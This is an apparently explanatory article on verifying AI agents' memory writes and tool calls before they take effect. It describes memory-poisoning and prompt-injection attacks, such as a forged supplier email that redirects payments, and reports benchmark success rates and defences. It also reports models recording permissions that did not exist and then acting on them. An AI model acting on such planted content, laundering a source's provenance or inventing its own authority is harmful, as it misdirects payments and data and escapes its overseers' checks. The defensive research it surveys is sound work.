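# Memory Writes and Tool Approval in AI Agents: What Must Be Verified Before an Agent Changes State or Acts

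## The agent loop and the points where it can be checked

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a payment. Many agents also have a long-term memory, where they save notes to read in later conversations. A tool call can change something outside the agent, and a saved note can change how the agent behaves later. Either change may be based on information that nobody has checked. The ordinary software around the model can delay the change until it has checked where the information came from and whether the information is still true.

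### How the loop runs

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and other software carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request. The application then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This cycle, called the *agent loop*, repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as reaching its length limit. The *runtime* is the software that drives the loop, keeps the memory and runs the tools.

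Who can check a tool call depends partly on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually receives the call only after it has finished. A company using such a tool can decide beforehand whether to enable it, but its code can do little to control individual calls.

Memory can work in the same way. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude request to view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory, and the application executes each operation on storage the developer controls. When the tool is on, Claude is also automatically instructed to view the directory before doing anything else, so notes from past sessions are among the first things it reads in a new session.

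The whole loop fits into two equations, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, uses to organise a survey of agent memory:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. In the first equation, $x_t$ is the input, which can be a user's message, a sensor reading or a value returned by a tool. $M_t$ is the whole memory, and $\mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t)$ is the part that a retrieval procedure selects for this input. The agent's goals are $g_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, in practice the language model with its learned parameters $\theta$, takes the input, the retrieved memory and the goals, and chooses the action $a_t$.

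The second equation gives $M_{t+1}$, the memory the next step starts with. The update procedure $\mathcal{U}$ computes it from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment and, if there is one, a reward-like signal $r_t$.

Du notes that in a well-designed system, $\mathcal{U}$ not only adds notes but also summarises them, removes duplicates, ranks them by priority, resolves contradictions and deletes. The model may request these operations, or fixed rules may trigger them, such as a summary after a set number of turns. The agent's actions determine what enters memory, and memory shapes its next actions, so "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". Du also compares $M_t$ to a belief state, decision theory's term for an internal summary that stands in for a world the agent cannot observe directly. If the summary is wrong, the agent will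 keep acting on it until something prompts it to check the world again.

### A supplier changes its bank account

Suppose a company's agent reads email from suppliers. An email under a supplier's name gives a new bank account for future payments, and the agent saves a note of it. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay that supplier. The agent retrieves the note, puts the account number into a payment request and proposes to send the money.

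The email may be genuine, or it may be a forgery, in which case the money goes to a thief. It may also have been genuine when it arrived but now be out of date, because the supplier has changed its account again.

In the equations, the email is the input $x_t$ at one step, and the user's request is the input at a much later step. By then the email is no longer in context, and only the note remains. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a detector that examines one turn at a time cannot examine both ends of such a chain together.

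An attacker can exploit an agent through *prompt injection*, which is text in a document or tool result that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Such attacks are possible because a language model processes the whole prompt as one run of text to predict what comes next, and enforces no boundary within it between instructions and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what the system can do with deterministic safeguards outside the model.

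*Memory poisoning* is planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. The *Memory* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems describes an adversary who uses prompt injection to plant a memory that persists into future chats. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, reports in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that Cisco researchers found a way to poison the memory of the coding agent Claude Code, starting from a routine developer workflow.

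However, an attacker can poison an agent's memory without injecting instructions. The forged supplier email can state a falsehood in the form of an ordinary business letter, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would find none. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karunanidhi in which plain false assertions got past the content screening being tested. The outdated email leads to the same wrong payment with no attacker involved.

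### Proposing and committing

Since the model may be deceived or simply mistaken, a good deal depends on treating what it writes as a proposal. The model proposes a note or a tool call; the runtime decides whether the proposal takes effect. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build a whole runtime around this separation, though they claim no formal guarantee of safety for it. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) sets it out in symbols. The model's part is only to read the history $h_t$ and produce a request $q_t$:

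$$q_t = \pi_\theta(h_t)$$

The request then goes to a mediator $\Gamma$, a piece of ordinary software, along with the authenticated identity of whoever is asking and a key $k_t$ that marks this particular operation. The mediator consults a configuration $D$, which the business controls, and its own record $z_t$ of pending and past requests. It returns a result $o_t$ and an updated record $z_{t+1}$:

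$$\Gamma(q_t, k_t; D, z_t) = (o_t, z_{t+1})$$

The mediator has to receive identity and authority from outside the arguments that the model writes. Otherwise a deceived model could write "approved by the finance director" as an argument. The key that lets the mediator recognise a retry of a payment it has already made should also come from outside those arguments, because a model that requests the same payment under a new key can cause a second payment. The experiments in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* used a script in place of the model, so they tested only the mediator and don't show how a real agent would behave when using it.

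*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the *commit* of a proposed action as the moment its effect becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the runtime can automatically undo. An edit to a scratch copy of a file commits when the runtime moves it into the real workspace, and a message commits when the runtime sends it. At that moment, the effect must satisfy the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's policy. All three carry a time subscript in the paper's notation because a permission that was valid when the task began can lapse before the agent uses it.

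*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a governed system as one that quarantines each new memory note until a validation step either promotes it to live memory or rejects it. A note commits when it is promoted, and later steps can then rely on it.

Few runtimes have this built in. The handler that executes Claude's memory requests is a natural place for a validation step, and Anthropic recommends using it to strip out sensitive data, cap file sizes, delete old files and reject paths outside the memory directory. None of these safeguards checks whether a note is true. The closest is advice to mark a feature complete in a long software project's progress log only after an end-to-end test has confirmed that it works.

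### Seven places for a gate

A *gate* is a check in the runtime that a proposed write or action must pass before it takes effect. Following a piece of information from its arrival to the action that depends on it, gates can stand at seven points:

1. **Storing.** Before a note enters memory, a gate can verify who or what supplied the content and whether that source may write this kind of note.
2. **Summarising or merging.** When the runtime condenses or combines notes, a gate can verify that the new text keeps a link to its sources and asserts nothing more firmly than they did.
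3. **Retrieving.** Before a note returns to the model's view, a gate can verify that it is still current and that this user and this task may draw on it.
4. **Planning.** When the model lays out its steps, a gate can verify that they follow from the user's request and that no retrieved text has added or redirected one.
5. **Approving.** For a consequential action, meaning a tool call with an outside effect that matters, a person or a classifier can verify that the exact action is one the user wants.
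6. **Dispatching.** Immediately before the tool runs, a gate can verify that the call is identical to the one that won approval and that the permission behind it has not lapsed.
7. **Recording the result.** Once the tool returns, a gate can verify what actually happened before the agent stores it as fact.

A check made before the agent acts can prevent damage, but it has less information than a check made afterwards, when the outcome is known but may be irreversible. Chen and colleagues describe a limit that applies to checks at any point. Each mechanism has access to only part of the agent's history, and if a legitimate history and a harmful one look the same in that part, no rule applied there can reliably tell them apart. In their example, an agent reads error logs containing a secret key, summarises the logs and posts the summary to a team channel. Each call is reasonable on its own,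 and the leak is visible only in the path from the log to the message.

The supplier payment has the same structure. A gate at dispatch that receives only a payee, an amount and an account number gets the same call whether the email was genuine or forged. To tell the two apart, it needs facts that were available weeks earlier, when the note went into memory. The gate that checks memory writes therefore has to record those facts as well as approve or reject the write.

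Published specifications cover some of these points better than others. The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft released in June 2026, defines eight moments at which a policy can intervene: when the agent starts up and shuts down, on the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. At each one, the policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate. None of the eight is specific to memory writes, and Microsoft leaves memory management to the agent framework. Where memory is a tool, as it is for Claude, the check before a tool call would catch the write. A summary that the runtime makes on its own schedule would be checked at best as another model call.

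OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a different project with the same initials, also defines hooks through which a platform can enforce policy while an agent runs. An OWASP hook specification places the tool-call check after the runtime extracts the arguments and before it calls the tool, which is the dispatching point in the list above.

Research has also been uneven across stages. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents by the stages each one covers, allowing several per work. Of these, 269 covered retrieval and 200 covered writing. Validation came up in 87, most of which handled it implicitly by filtering at retrieval, and only 27 offered any way to roll back a decision caused by a bad record. They do not present the corpus as a full census of the field, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

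### Provenance and finding status

The checks at these gates mainly use provenance and finding status. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it was derived from. The runtime can use it to assign a trust label that the model cannot change. A *finding* is a claim about the world that the agent stores or relies on, such as "this supplier's account number is now the one in the email". *Finding status* is whether that claim is unverified, verified, contested, superseded or retracted when the agent uses it.

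For the supplier's account, the provenance is the original email, with its date and sender address, and the note the agent made from it. Later events do not change the provenance, but they can change the status without anyone editing the note. The status starts as unverified and becomes verified if someone confirms the account by calling the supplier on a number the company already had. It becomes contested if an invoice arrives with different details, superseded if the supplier changes its account again, and retracted if the supplier replies that it never sent the email.

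Whether a source is trusted and whether its information is correct are separate questions. The company's own payment register is a trusted source, but it may list an account that the supplier closed in the spring. The email may be correct even though it comes from outside and deserves little trust.

Du recommends several remedies for stale memory, including preferring the newest record and ranking a user's statement above the agent's own inference. Both are sensible defaults, but neither is enough alone in the supplier case. If the agent prefers the newest record, it will use the email, whether or not it is forged. If it prefers the better source, it will use the register and pay a closed account if the supplier really has moved. Du also recommends flagging contradictions for someone to resolve. This exposes the conflict, but resolving it takes evidence from outside the memory.

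Some experimental evidence supports keeping provenance separate from truth. In Karunanidhi's study, as Lin and colleagues report it, penalising items from untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy lost to false assertions, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence from those sources. A system that uses provenance as a stand-in for truth will sometimes lose legitimate evidence in this way.

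A memory that stores only text can carry neither property. Ding and colleagues model a stored item as a record with eight fields, only one of which is the remembered content. Other fields hold its provenance, the authority that allows it to influence an action, the scope within which the agent may use it, and whether later information may revise it. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

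Lin and colleagues point out that a gate only applies an admission policy when it admits a note to memory, and that using the stored value in an action requires two further checks, one on its factual basis and one on the permission to act. For example, a clerk who confirms the new account number by telephone has verified the number but has not authorised anyone to send money to it.

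## Checks before a memory is written

Once an agent saves a note about a forged email, the email has a lasting influence on the agent without further action by the attacker, and usually without anyone having decided that it should. The note also looks more trustworthy than the email did, because it is stored among the agent's own records rather than in an inbox under a stranger's address, and most agents treat those records as established.

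A bad note can also cause harm after going unused for a long time. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a false compliance rule in the documents an agent searched, instructing it to copy outgoing mail to an outside address. When a later request asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to that address in any of 40 runs. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send it, the model sent the copy in all 20 runs.

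### How outside text reaches memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels for memory writes by what starts a write and what decides its content. An agent may save something because a piece of text tells it to. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, may ask it to save whatever the model judges important. The agent may save a summary when the conversation outgrows the context window or the session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which they follow when a similar task comes up.

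The supplier's email from the previous section could enter memory by several of these routes. "Please update your records" reads as a command, a new account number is important, and a summary of the day's correspondence would probably include it.

Dash and colleagues trace the exposure to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which information came from which source. Two are in the prompts, where the criteria for saving are vague and the instructions for summarising do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the architecture, and the most obvious is that the system saves the notes the model selects without checking them first.

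### How often poisoning succeeds

To measure the effect, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often hostile content entered memory and how often the stored content then affected a later session. OpenClaw stored the content in 34.25% of cases on average, and HERMES in 66.67%. The stored content affected a later session in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

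Since both agents used the same model, the gap must come from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The features that make HERMES good at long projects also make it easier to poison. The absolute rates should be treated with some caution because, for email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark pasted the hostile text into the context, labeled as external, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

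In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested the route the supplier's email would take by sending disguised messages to personal assistants that process incoming mail. One message claimed that a colleague's address had changed. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the attacks got their content into memory and about 60% later changed what the agent did. The 98% is a poor measure of how persuasive the emails were, because long-term memory agents tend to retain every interaction.

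*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of models. Each of its 1,227 hand-checked cases has an innocent background, one or more poisoned messages, and a later request whose correct answer differs from the one the attacker wants. The researchers ran every case on ten models, with and without the poison, using three ways of storing notes. With clean memory, the models answered correctly 94.4% of the time on average. With poisoned memory and no defence, they gave the attacker's answer in 62.55% of cases, ranging from 54.67% for GPT-4o to 66.87% for GPT-5.

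GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy on clean memory and the highest rate of corruption. A model that is good at using its notes apparently also acts on bad ones, so there is little reason to expect newer models to solve the problem by themselves. Poison succeeded consistently more often when it arrived in a tool's result or a message from another agent than when a user typed it, and a company's staff are least likely to be watching those two channels.

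Earlier, in 2025, Dong and colleagues reported even higher figures for MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user of a shared agent plants misleading records just by asking it questions. Injection success was above 95%, and attack success was above 70% on most datasets. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-examined the attack in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker tries to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another.

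When the memory started empty, as in the researchers' baseline, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers first put six correct records in the memory, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent retrieved only three records per question, and these tended to be the correct ones. When the researchers let it retrieve ten, the success rates rose to 38% and 27.27%.

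This was a small experiment, with one pair of patients and a simple retrieval method that compares strings letter by letter. The attack also still works in some settings. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, ran the released version against the same kind of hospital agent in October 2026, and with no defence it misdirected 66.7% of the victim's questions. The safest reading is that correct records protect an agent when they compete with poisoned records for a few places in the context. They offer much less protection when an agent loads its saved memory without a search, as HERMES does, or when the memory holds nothing yet on the subject.

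### Why reading the text is not enough

The obvious remedy is to inspect each note before storing it and reject suspicious ones. Gao and colleagues tested a dozen defences, most of which work this way, and sorted the attacks into three levels by when the harm becomes visible.

At level one, a single record is obviously harmful, such as a note that replaces a known address with the attacker's. At level two, the attacker spreads the message over several records that are each plausible. For example, the attacker might write one note saying that a supplier has two accounts, another saying that the newer one clears payments faster, and a third with the newer account's number. At level three, a single record has no effect until an ordinary event, such as the end of the month. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent gave the attacker's answer.

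| Defence | Level one | Level two | Level three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Sanitising each record before storage | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% |
| Checking each record against trusted memories | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| A language model judging each write | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |
| Consistency and novelty checks plus source weighting at retrieval | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% |

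Sanitising strips suspicious wrappers and instructions from a record, then saves it to memory if its remaining risk score is low enough. It removed about four fifths of level-one corruption but only about half of the corruption at other levels.

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause by removing records from the retrieved set and running the request again. Let $r$ be the agent's response with all its retrieved records, $r_{-i}$ the response without record $i$, and $r_{-ij}$ the response without both $i$ and $j$. With $d$ as a measure of how far two responses differ, the influence of one record and the interaction between two are

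$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}), \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij}).$$

If an attack needs both records, removing either one defeats it, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The sum of the separate effects is then larger than the joint effect, so $\Omega_{ij}$ is positive. It averaged 0.176 at level two. A filter cannot measure $\Omega_{ij}$ when the first fragment arrives, because the others do not exist yet.

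Filters built to detect prompt injection also miss many memory-poisoning attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model and caught 67.67% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless text. It detected 84.44% of attacks that contained an explicit command or trigger, but only 42.50% of those that stated something false in an ordinary tone. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Some filters are also in the wrong place. Leong found that hostile text bypassed filters on the user's input because it arrived through document retrieval.

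A model that judges whether a memory can be trusted may be too strict or too lenient. Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score based largely on a guard model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the system rejected all 23 candidates it scored, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so the poisoned memories would also have passed any later filter that relied on the score.

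A check that is too strict also blocks legitimate updates. As a control, Gao and colleagues ran a version that rejected every write. The attacker's answer appeared in just 3.70% of cases, but the agent correctly answered only 2.20% of the questions that depended on a legitimate update.

### The steps of a write gate

A better gate checks a note's source and what the note would be allowed to change, as well as its content. The published designs differ in detail, but their checks can be arranged in a fairly natural order.

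*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) proposes a six-part record for each note: its content, the channel it came through, the principal (the person or system) that submitted it, that principal's level of authority, the note's scope, and how long it should last. *MemTX* (2026) adds the period for which a note is valid, the roles that may read or change it, and links to the records it derives from. The model should fill in as little of this as possible. In *Membrane* (2026), a safety memory for agents, the model writes only the content. Ordinary code sets the fields that determine a record's standing and rejects any write that does not fit the required form.

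For the supplier's email, the content would be the new account number and the channel would be external email. The scope would be payments to this supplier, and the duration would be indefinite, which is itself a reason for care.

The runtime should determine a text's origin from the channel that delivered it, just as it takes identity and authority from outside a tool call's arguments. It should not rely on claims in an email about the email itself, or on the sender's name unless the mail system has authenticated it. The gate in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) ignores provenance hints in a memory's text and uses only metadata that the platform recorded. Origins are harder to track in summaries, which combine text from several sources and often lose the labels that identify them.

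*Epistemic Guard* (2026) enforces the rule with digital signatures. Its store accepts writes from five kinds of origin, and each write must carry a valid signature over its contents. The store rejects untrusted tool content and the model's own narration, so an agent cannot turn a guess into a stored fact by writing it down. It also rejects a forged key or an altered record before the database changes.

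**The authority.** A genuine source can still claim more than it is entitled to. The supplier may announce its own account number, but it has no business telling the agent to skip the usual approval for large payments. Roy and Basu check this by working out which parts of a system a note would affect, including parts that depend on those it names. If $C_O$ is that set, and $q_i$ is the importance of part $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the access risk is

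$$R_{\text{access}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C_O} q_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{unauthorised}(i)]}{\sum_{i \in C_O} q_i}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\text{unauthorised}(i)]$ is 1 if the principal has no rights over part $i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an employee may edit the address book, with importance 0.3, but not the payment system, with importance 0.9. A note that affects both would have an access risk of 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.75.

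**Support and conflict.** The gate can then compare the note with its source and with what the memory already holds. *MemTxn* (2026), a separate system from MemTX, commits a value only if its source supports it. In its example, an edit that reverses the meaning of a return policy fails this check. The check catches the agent's misreadings, but it misses a forged number in a forged email because the email supports the number.

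Comparison with existing records can catch the forgery, at a cost. The consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested gives a new note $x$ a risk score against each trusted record $m$:

$$r(x,m) = \min\big(1,\ 0.45\,a(x,m) + 0.35\,s(x,m) + 0.20\,u(x)\big)$$

Here $a$ measures how many words the new note and the old record share, $s$ whether they disagree on details such as an address or a domain, and $u$ whether the new note uses words like "update" or "replace". The check rejects a note when its highest risk score exceeds 0.58. If the supplier's email has an $a$ of 0.6 and both $s$ and $u$ are 1, its risk score is 0.82, and the check rejects it. The check would also reject a genuine notice, since any genuine update is about the same subject, changes a detail and is worded as an update.

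The accuracy figures in *MemPoison* give little indication of how many legitimate updates the check would have rejected. The check admitted the benign background content without scoring it, so the 93.71% accuracy on clean tasks does not measure these rejections. A conflict is a better reason to hold a note for confirmation than to discard it.

Corroboration can help settle a conflict if the gate counts sources properly. *Epistemic Guard* merges near-identical passages from different websites before counting, so ten copies of one claim count as one source. It also sets separate standards of proof for mentioning a claim casually, saving it as an inference, asserting it without qualification and basing an irreversible action on it.

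**The verdict.** A gate that can only accept or reject notes will make many avoidable mistakes, both admitting bad notes and rejecting useful ones. It helps if the gate can also accept a note with limits on its use, or quarantine it outside live memory until someone has reviewed it. In *MemTX*, a record moves from raw through tentative, validated and committed to action-safe, so a committed note may still be unfit to support an action. A record can also be quarantined and may later return. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) similarly separates the stages, with one gate that admits evidence to memory and a second that decides whether the evidence is sufficient for a lasting belief.

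Roy and Basu give the most explicit rules for reaching a verdict. Their gate assigns a source a trust of 0 if it is external and unverified, 0.5 if only one of these is true, and 1 if it is internal and verified. Any note from a source with a trust of 0 goes into quarantine, regardless of content. A note enters memory directly only if it comes from a trusted internal source with the right permissions, belongs to a harmless category and has low-risk wording. Most other notes wait for human review, but those with a high enough combined risk score go into quarantine. The gate logs the values behind each decision, with reasons drawn from fixed templates, so the same input and settings always produce the same explanation.

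GPT-4 generated 1,000 scenarios for the evaluation, and Roy and Basu used 700 for training and 300 for testing. On those 300, the best version of the gate chose the right verdict 91.7% of the time, and every version stopped all the external attacks. The second result follows from the rule. The full set contained 300 external writes and 300 attacks, which appear to be the same scenarios, so the test probably never measured how many harmless outside notes the rule would lock away. In a company whose agent reads supplier email all day, most of the notes locked away could be harmless.

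Roy and Basu acknowledge that their formula for projecting damage to the system does not account for insiders. It multiplies by one minus trust, and a verified employee has a trust of 1, so the projected damage from a stolen staff account is zero. The gate then depends on a classifier to detect dangerous wording and send the note to a person. All four classifiers they tried had trouble with pairs of notes that read alike but have opposite effects on security.

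Checking notes one at a time will not detect an attack that only becomes harmful when notes are combined. Lin and colleagues describe MemGov, which examines a set of candidate records together and returns either a compatible set or the constraints that conflict. Torres and colleagues pair a policy on what to save with a screen on what the agent retrieves, and report a large fall in successful attacks with little loss of usefulness.

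### Keeping a rejected note out

A correct verdict does little good if the note has already taken effect. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* addresses this with a design called Mediated Write-Path, in which the software that runs the agent loop has no credential for writing to memory. It can only submit a candidate to a single commit gate, which holds the credential, so a deceived model or a bug in the loop has no other way to reach the store. *Membrane* shows the danger of leaving another path open, since a record inserted directly into its store skips all validation and starts with the same default authority as any other.

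One of the two places where a rejected note can survive is the store itself. Under the paper's standard, a rejected note must leave no row in the database, no entry in the vector index used for searching, and no change in the memory's version number. For comparison, the researchers built a gate that applied the same policy but wrote each note before checking it. The gate deleted the rejected notes, but the version number had already changed, and probes showed that each note had been visible before its deletion, so another process could have read it.

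The other place is the agent's next turn. If the model isn't told that the gate refused its note, it may keep reasoning as though the note were sound. The supplier's new account number could then end up in a payment an hour later, even though it was never saved to memory. Mediated Write-Path therefore feeds the gate's decision back into the agent's loop. Where memory is a tool, the natural way to do this is to return the refusal as the tool's result.

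In a controlled test with trustworthy labels, none of 150 rejected attack writes left a trace in storage. Feeding the verdict back cut leakage into the next turn from 100% to 0%. These results show that the gate can fully enforce a rejection, but it doesn't always reject harmful writes. It committed every harmful note submitted in testing that suited its claimed source and contained no suspicious keywords.

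Protection depends just as much on the labels. When 20% of them were wrong at random, at least 86.7% of the label-dependent attacks still left no trace, but protection collapsed when an attacker could forge the relevant labels. The design needs to take origins from the channel, as *Epistemic Guard* does, and it needs a defense against notes that look acceptable.

### Limiting what a note may do

*SAFE-Mem* offers such an answer by giving up the attempt to judge whether a note is good. Li and colleagues store almost everything and restrict what each claim can be used for. They sort claims into five kinds, ordered by how much of the agent's conduct they would bind:

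$$\text{description} < \text{attribute} < \text{preference} < \text{rule} < \text{permission}$$

A description records what a source said, without committing anyone to it. An attribute states a fact about someone or something. A preference guides choices made for a user. A rule applies whenever its condition holds. A permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may rely on.

Each claim $c$ has a kind $\kappa(c)$, which the model assigns when it extracts the claim, and an authority $\alpha(c)$, which is the strongest kind its source is entitled to establish. The authority comes from the runtime's record of the channel. A user's own words can establish anything up to a permission, but a web page, email or document can establish only a description. The claim then serves at the lower of the two levels:

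$$\lambda(c) = \min\big(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)\big)$$

An email that grants the agent a permission is therefore stored as a description of the email, not as a permission. The attacker controls the wording and may influence the kind of memory entry, but neither can give the claim more authority than its channel allows.

When a request $q$ arrives, a classifier that reads only the request decides what kind of claim the answer needs, $u(q)$, and whom the request concerns, $t(q)$. A claim $c$ is available if $\lambda(c) \geq u(q)$ and, for anything stronger than a description, $t(q)$ falls within the claim's scope, the set of people over whom its source has authority. The system applies this test before it ranks claims by relevance, so a poisoned claim cannot become available by closely matching the request.

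The agent can use the email to tell the user what the supplier wrote about its bank details, but not to pay the supplier. A second check applies when the agent calls a tool. It refuses the call if an identifier in the arguments is missing from the user's request and appears only in memories below the required level. For tool calls, the required level is always attribute or higher. The new account number would fail this check whether the email was forged or genuine, so the payment would have to wait for someone to confirm it.

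On MPBench, this cut the rate at which answers endorsed or acted on the poison from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra, and from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini. The system still stored the poison in 38.0% and 57.6% of the attack cases, but the poison reached the context for the attacked request in only 1.1% and 2.8%. The researchers also rewrote every attack with the defence in mind, for instance by signing a document in the account owner's name. The attacks' success rate changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on the three models tested.

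A yes-or-no verdict can withhold content that users asked the agent to remember. On GPT-4o-mini, TMA-NM, a stricter defence that withholds everything derived from outside content, allowed 2.4% of attacks, slightly fewer than SAFE-Mem. But when users had explicitly asked the agent to remember something, the agent could recall it only 9.6% of the time under TMA-NM, because most such requests reached the agent alongside outside material. The rate was 85.9% with SAFE-Mem and 79.5% with no defence.

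The scope rule helped stop MINJA, an attack by a legitimate user of a shared memory. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the check at the tool call stopped all of that code from running. Without the scope rule, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%.

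SAFE-Mem is weaker where it has to interpret language. When a document only suggested something about the user, the agent with SAFE-Mem avoided repeating it as fact in only about half of the cases, compared with roughly 95% or more under TMA-NM. The request classifier is also a language model. Running on GPT-5.6-terra, it agreed with human labels about whether a description would be enough for 94.0% of requests. If it wrongly decides that a description is enough, an untrusted claim can enter the answer, though the check on tool calls still applies.

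Users can also raise a claim's authority. If a user tells the agent to remember the settings in a document, the agent raises those claims to the kind named in the request. This is a form of *endorsement*, a recorded decision by a trusted party that raises the trust label of one specific item. Without endorsement, an agent could never act on anything it learned from outside. But if a user believes the forged email and says "remember the new account", the forgery gains enough authority to support a payment.

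## Keeping track of where a memory came from

The runtime can label a supplier's email as outside content when it arrives, but the agent rarely keeps the original text. It may shorten the email to one line, merge that line with older notes about the supplier, and later condense the combined notes into a profile. If the profile lists an account ending in 4471 for paying the supplier, and nothing links that number to the email, the number looks like something the company already knew. *Provenance laundering* is the loss of an untrusted source label when an agent summarises or merges content, or passes it through a trusted tool.

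### How a label gets lost

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three routes. The first is the agent's own summary, as with the supplier's profile. The second is a trusted tool that repeats outside content. For example, a company may trust its invoicing system, but if suppliers can type comments into their invoices, a lookup returns the suppliers' words as if they came from the system. The third is an attacker planting several items that appear to agree. If the same account number turns up in an email, an invoice and a web page, a check that only counts matching items will count three sources when there is only one.

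The summary route has the most evidence. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested six language models by having them save memories of outside content, using attack cases built on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the saved memories presented the content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Many of these memories caused no immediate harm. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, 99.0% hid their source in this way, but only 8.3% led to an unauthorised action in the later task. An agent can therefore have a low attack success rate even when most of its saved memories misrepresent their source.

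Sometimes the fault lies in the agent's software rather than the model. A coding agent that runs for long enough has to replace its conversation with a summary to free up context. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine released agents by placing a false approval in material the agent reads. Five of the agents convert the conversation to plain text before summarizing it, so only ordinary text separates the user's messages from a tool's results. The false approval entered the summary as the user's own instruction in 87–100% of trials with those five agents, and in none with the other four, which keep each message's author in a separate data field.

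Laundering doesn't need an attacker either. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had seven models keep a running record of what an agent was allowed to do in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. For up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, the models recorded a permission that did not exist. Once a false permission was in memory, the agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

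Storing a memory's authority separately from its text seems to help a good deal. In an end-to-end test, *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) compared agents with and without an automatically predicted authority label on each memory. The labels cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%, and agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks either way.

### The rule from information-flow control

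Labels that follow information wherever it goes are a much older idea than language models. In 1976 Dorothy Denning described a *lattice* of security levels, an ordering that determines where information may flow and what level two pieces of information receive when combined. K. J. Biba's 1977 report for MITRE applied a similar approach to integrity, meaning how far a system can rely on its data. Under his principle, low-integrity input cannot raise the trust of anything it feeds into.

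Without exceptions, this principle would mean that an agent could never act on outside information. Systems therefore need some form of endorsement, but it is difficult to stop an attacker from triggering it. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden addressed this in 2017 with *nonmalleable information flow control*. Under their rules, only a party trusted on the data may raise its integrity, and the contents of untrusted data can never do so. An email is therefore no more trusted for describing its own contents as "confirmed by the bank".

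### A summary is only as trusted as its weakest source

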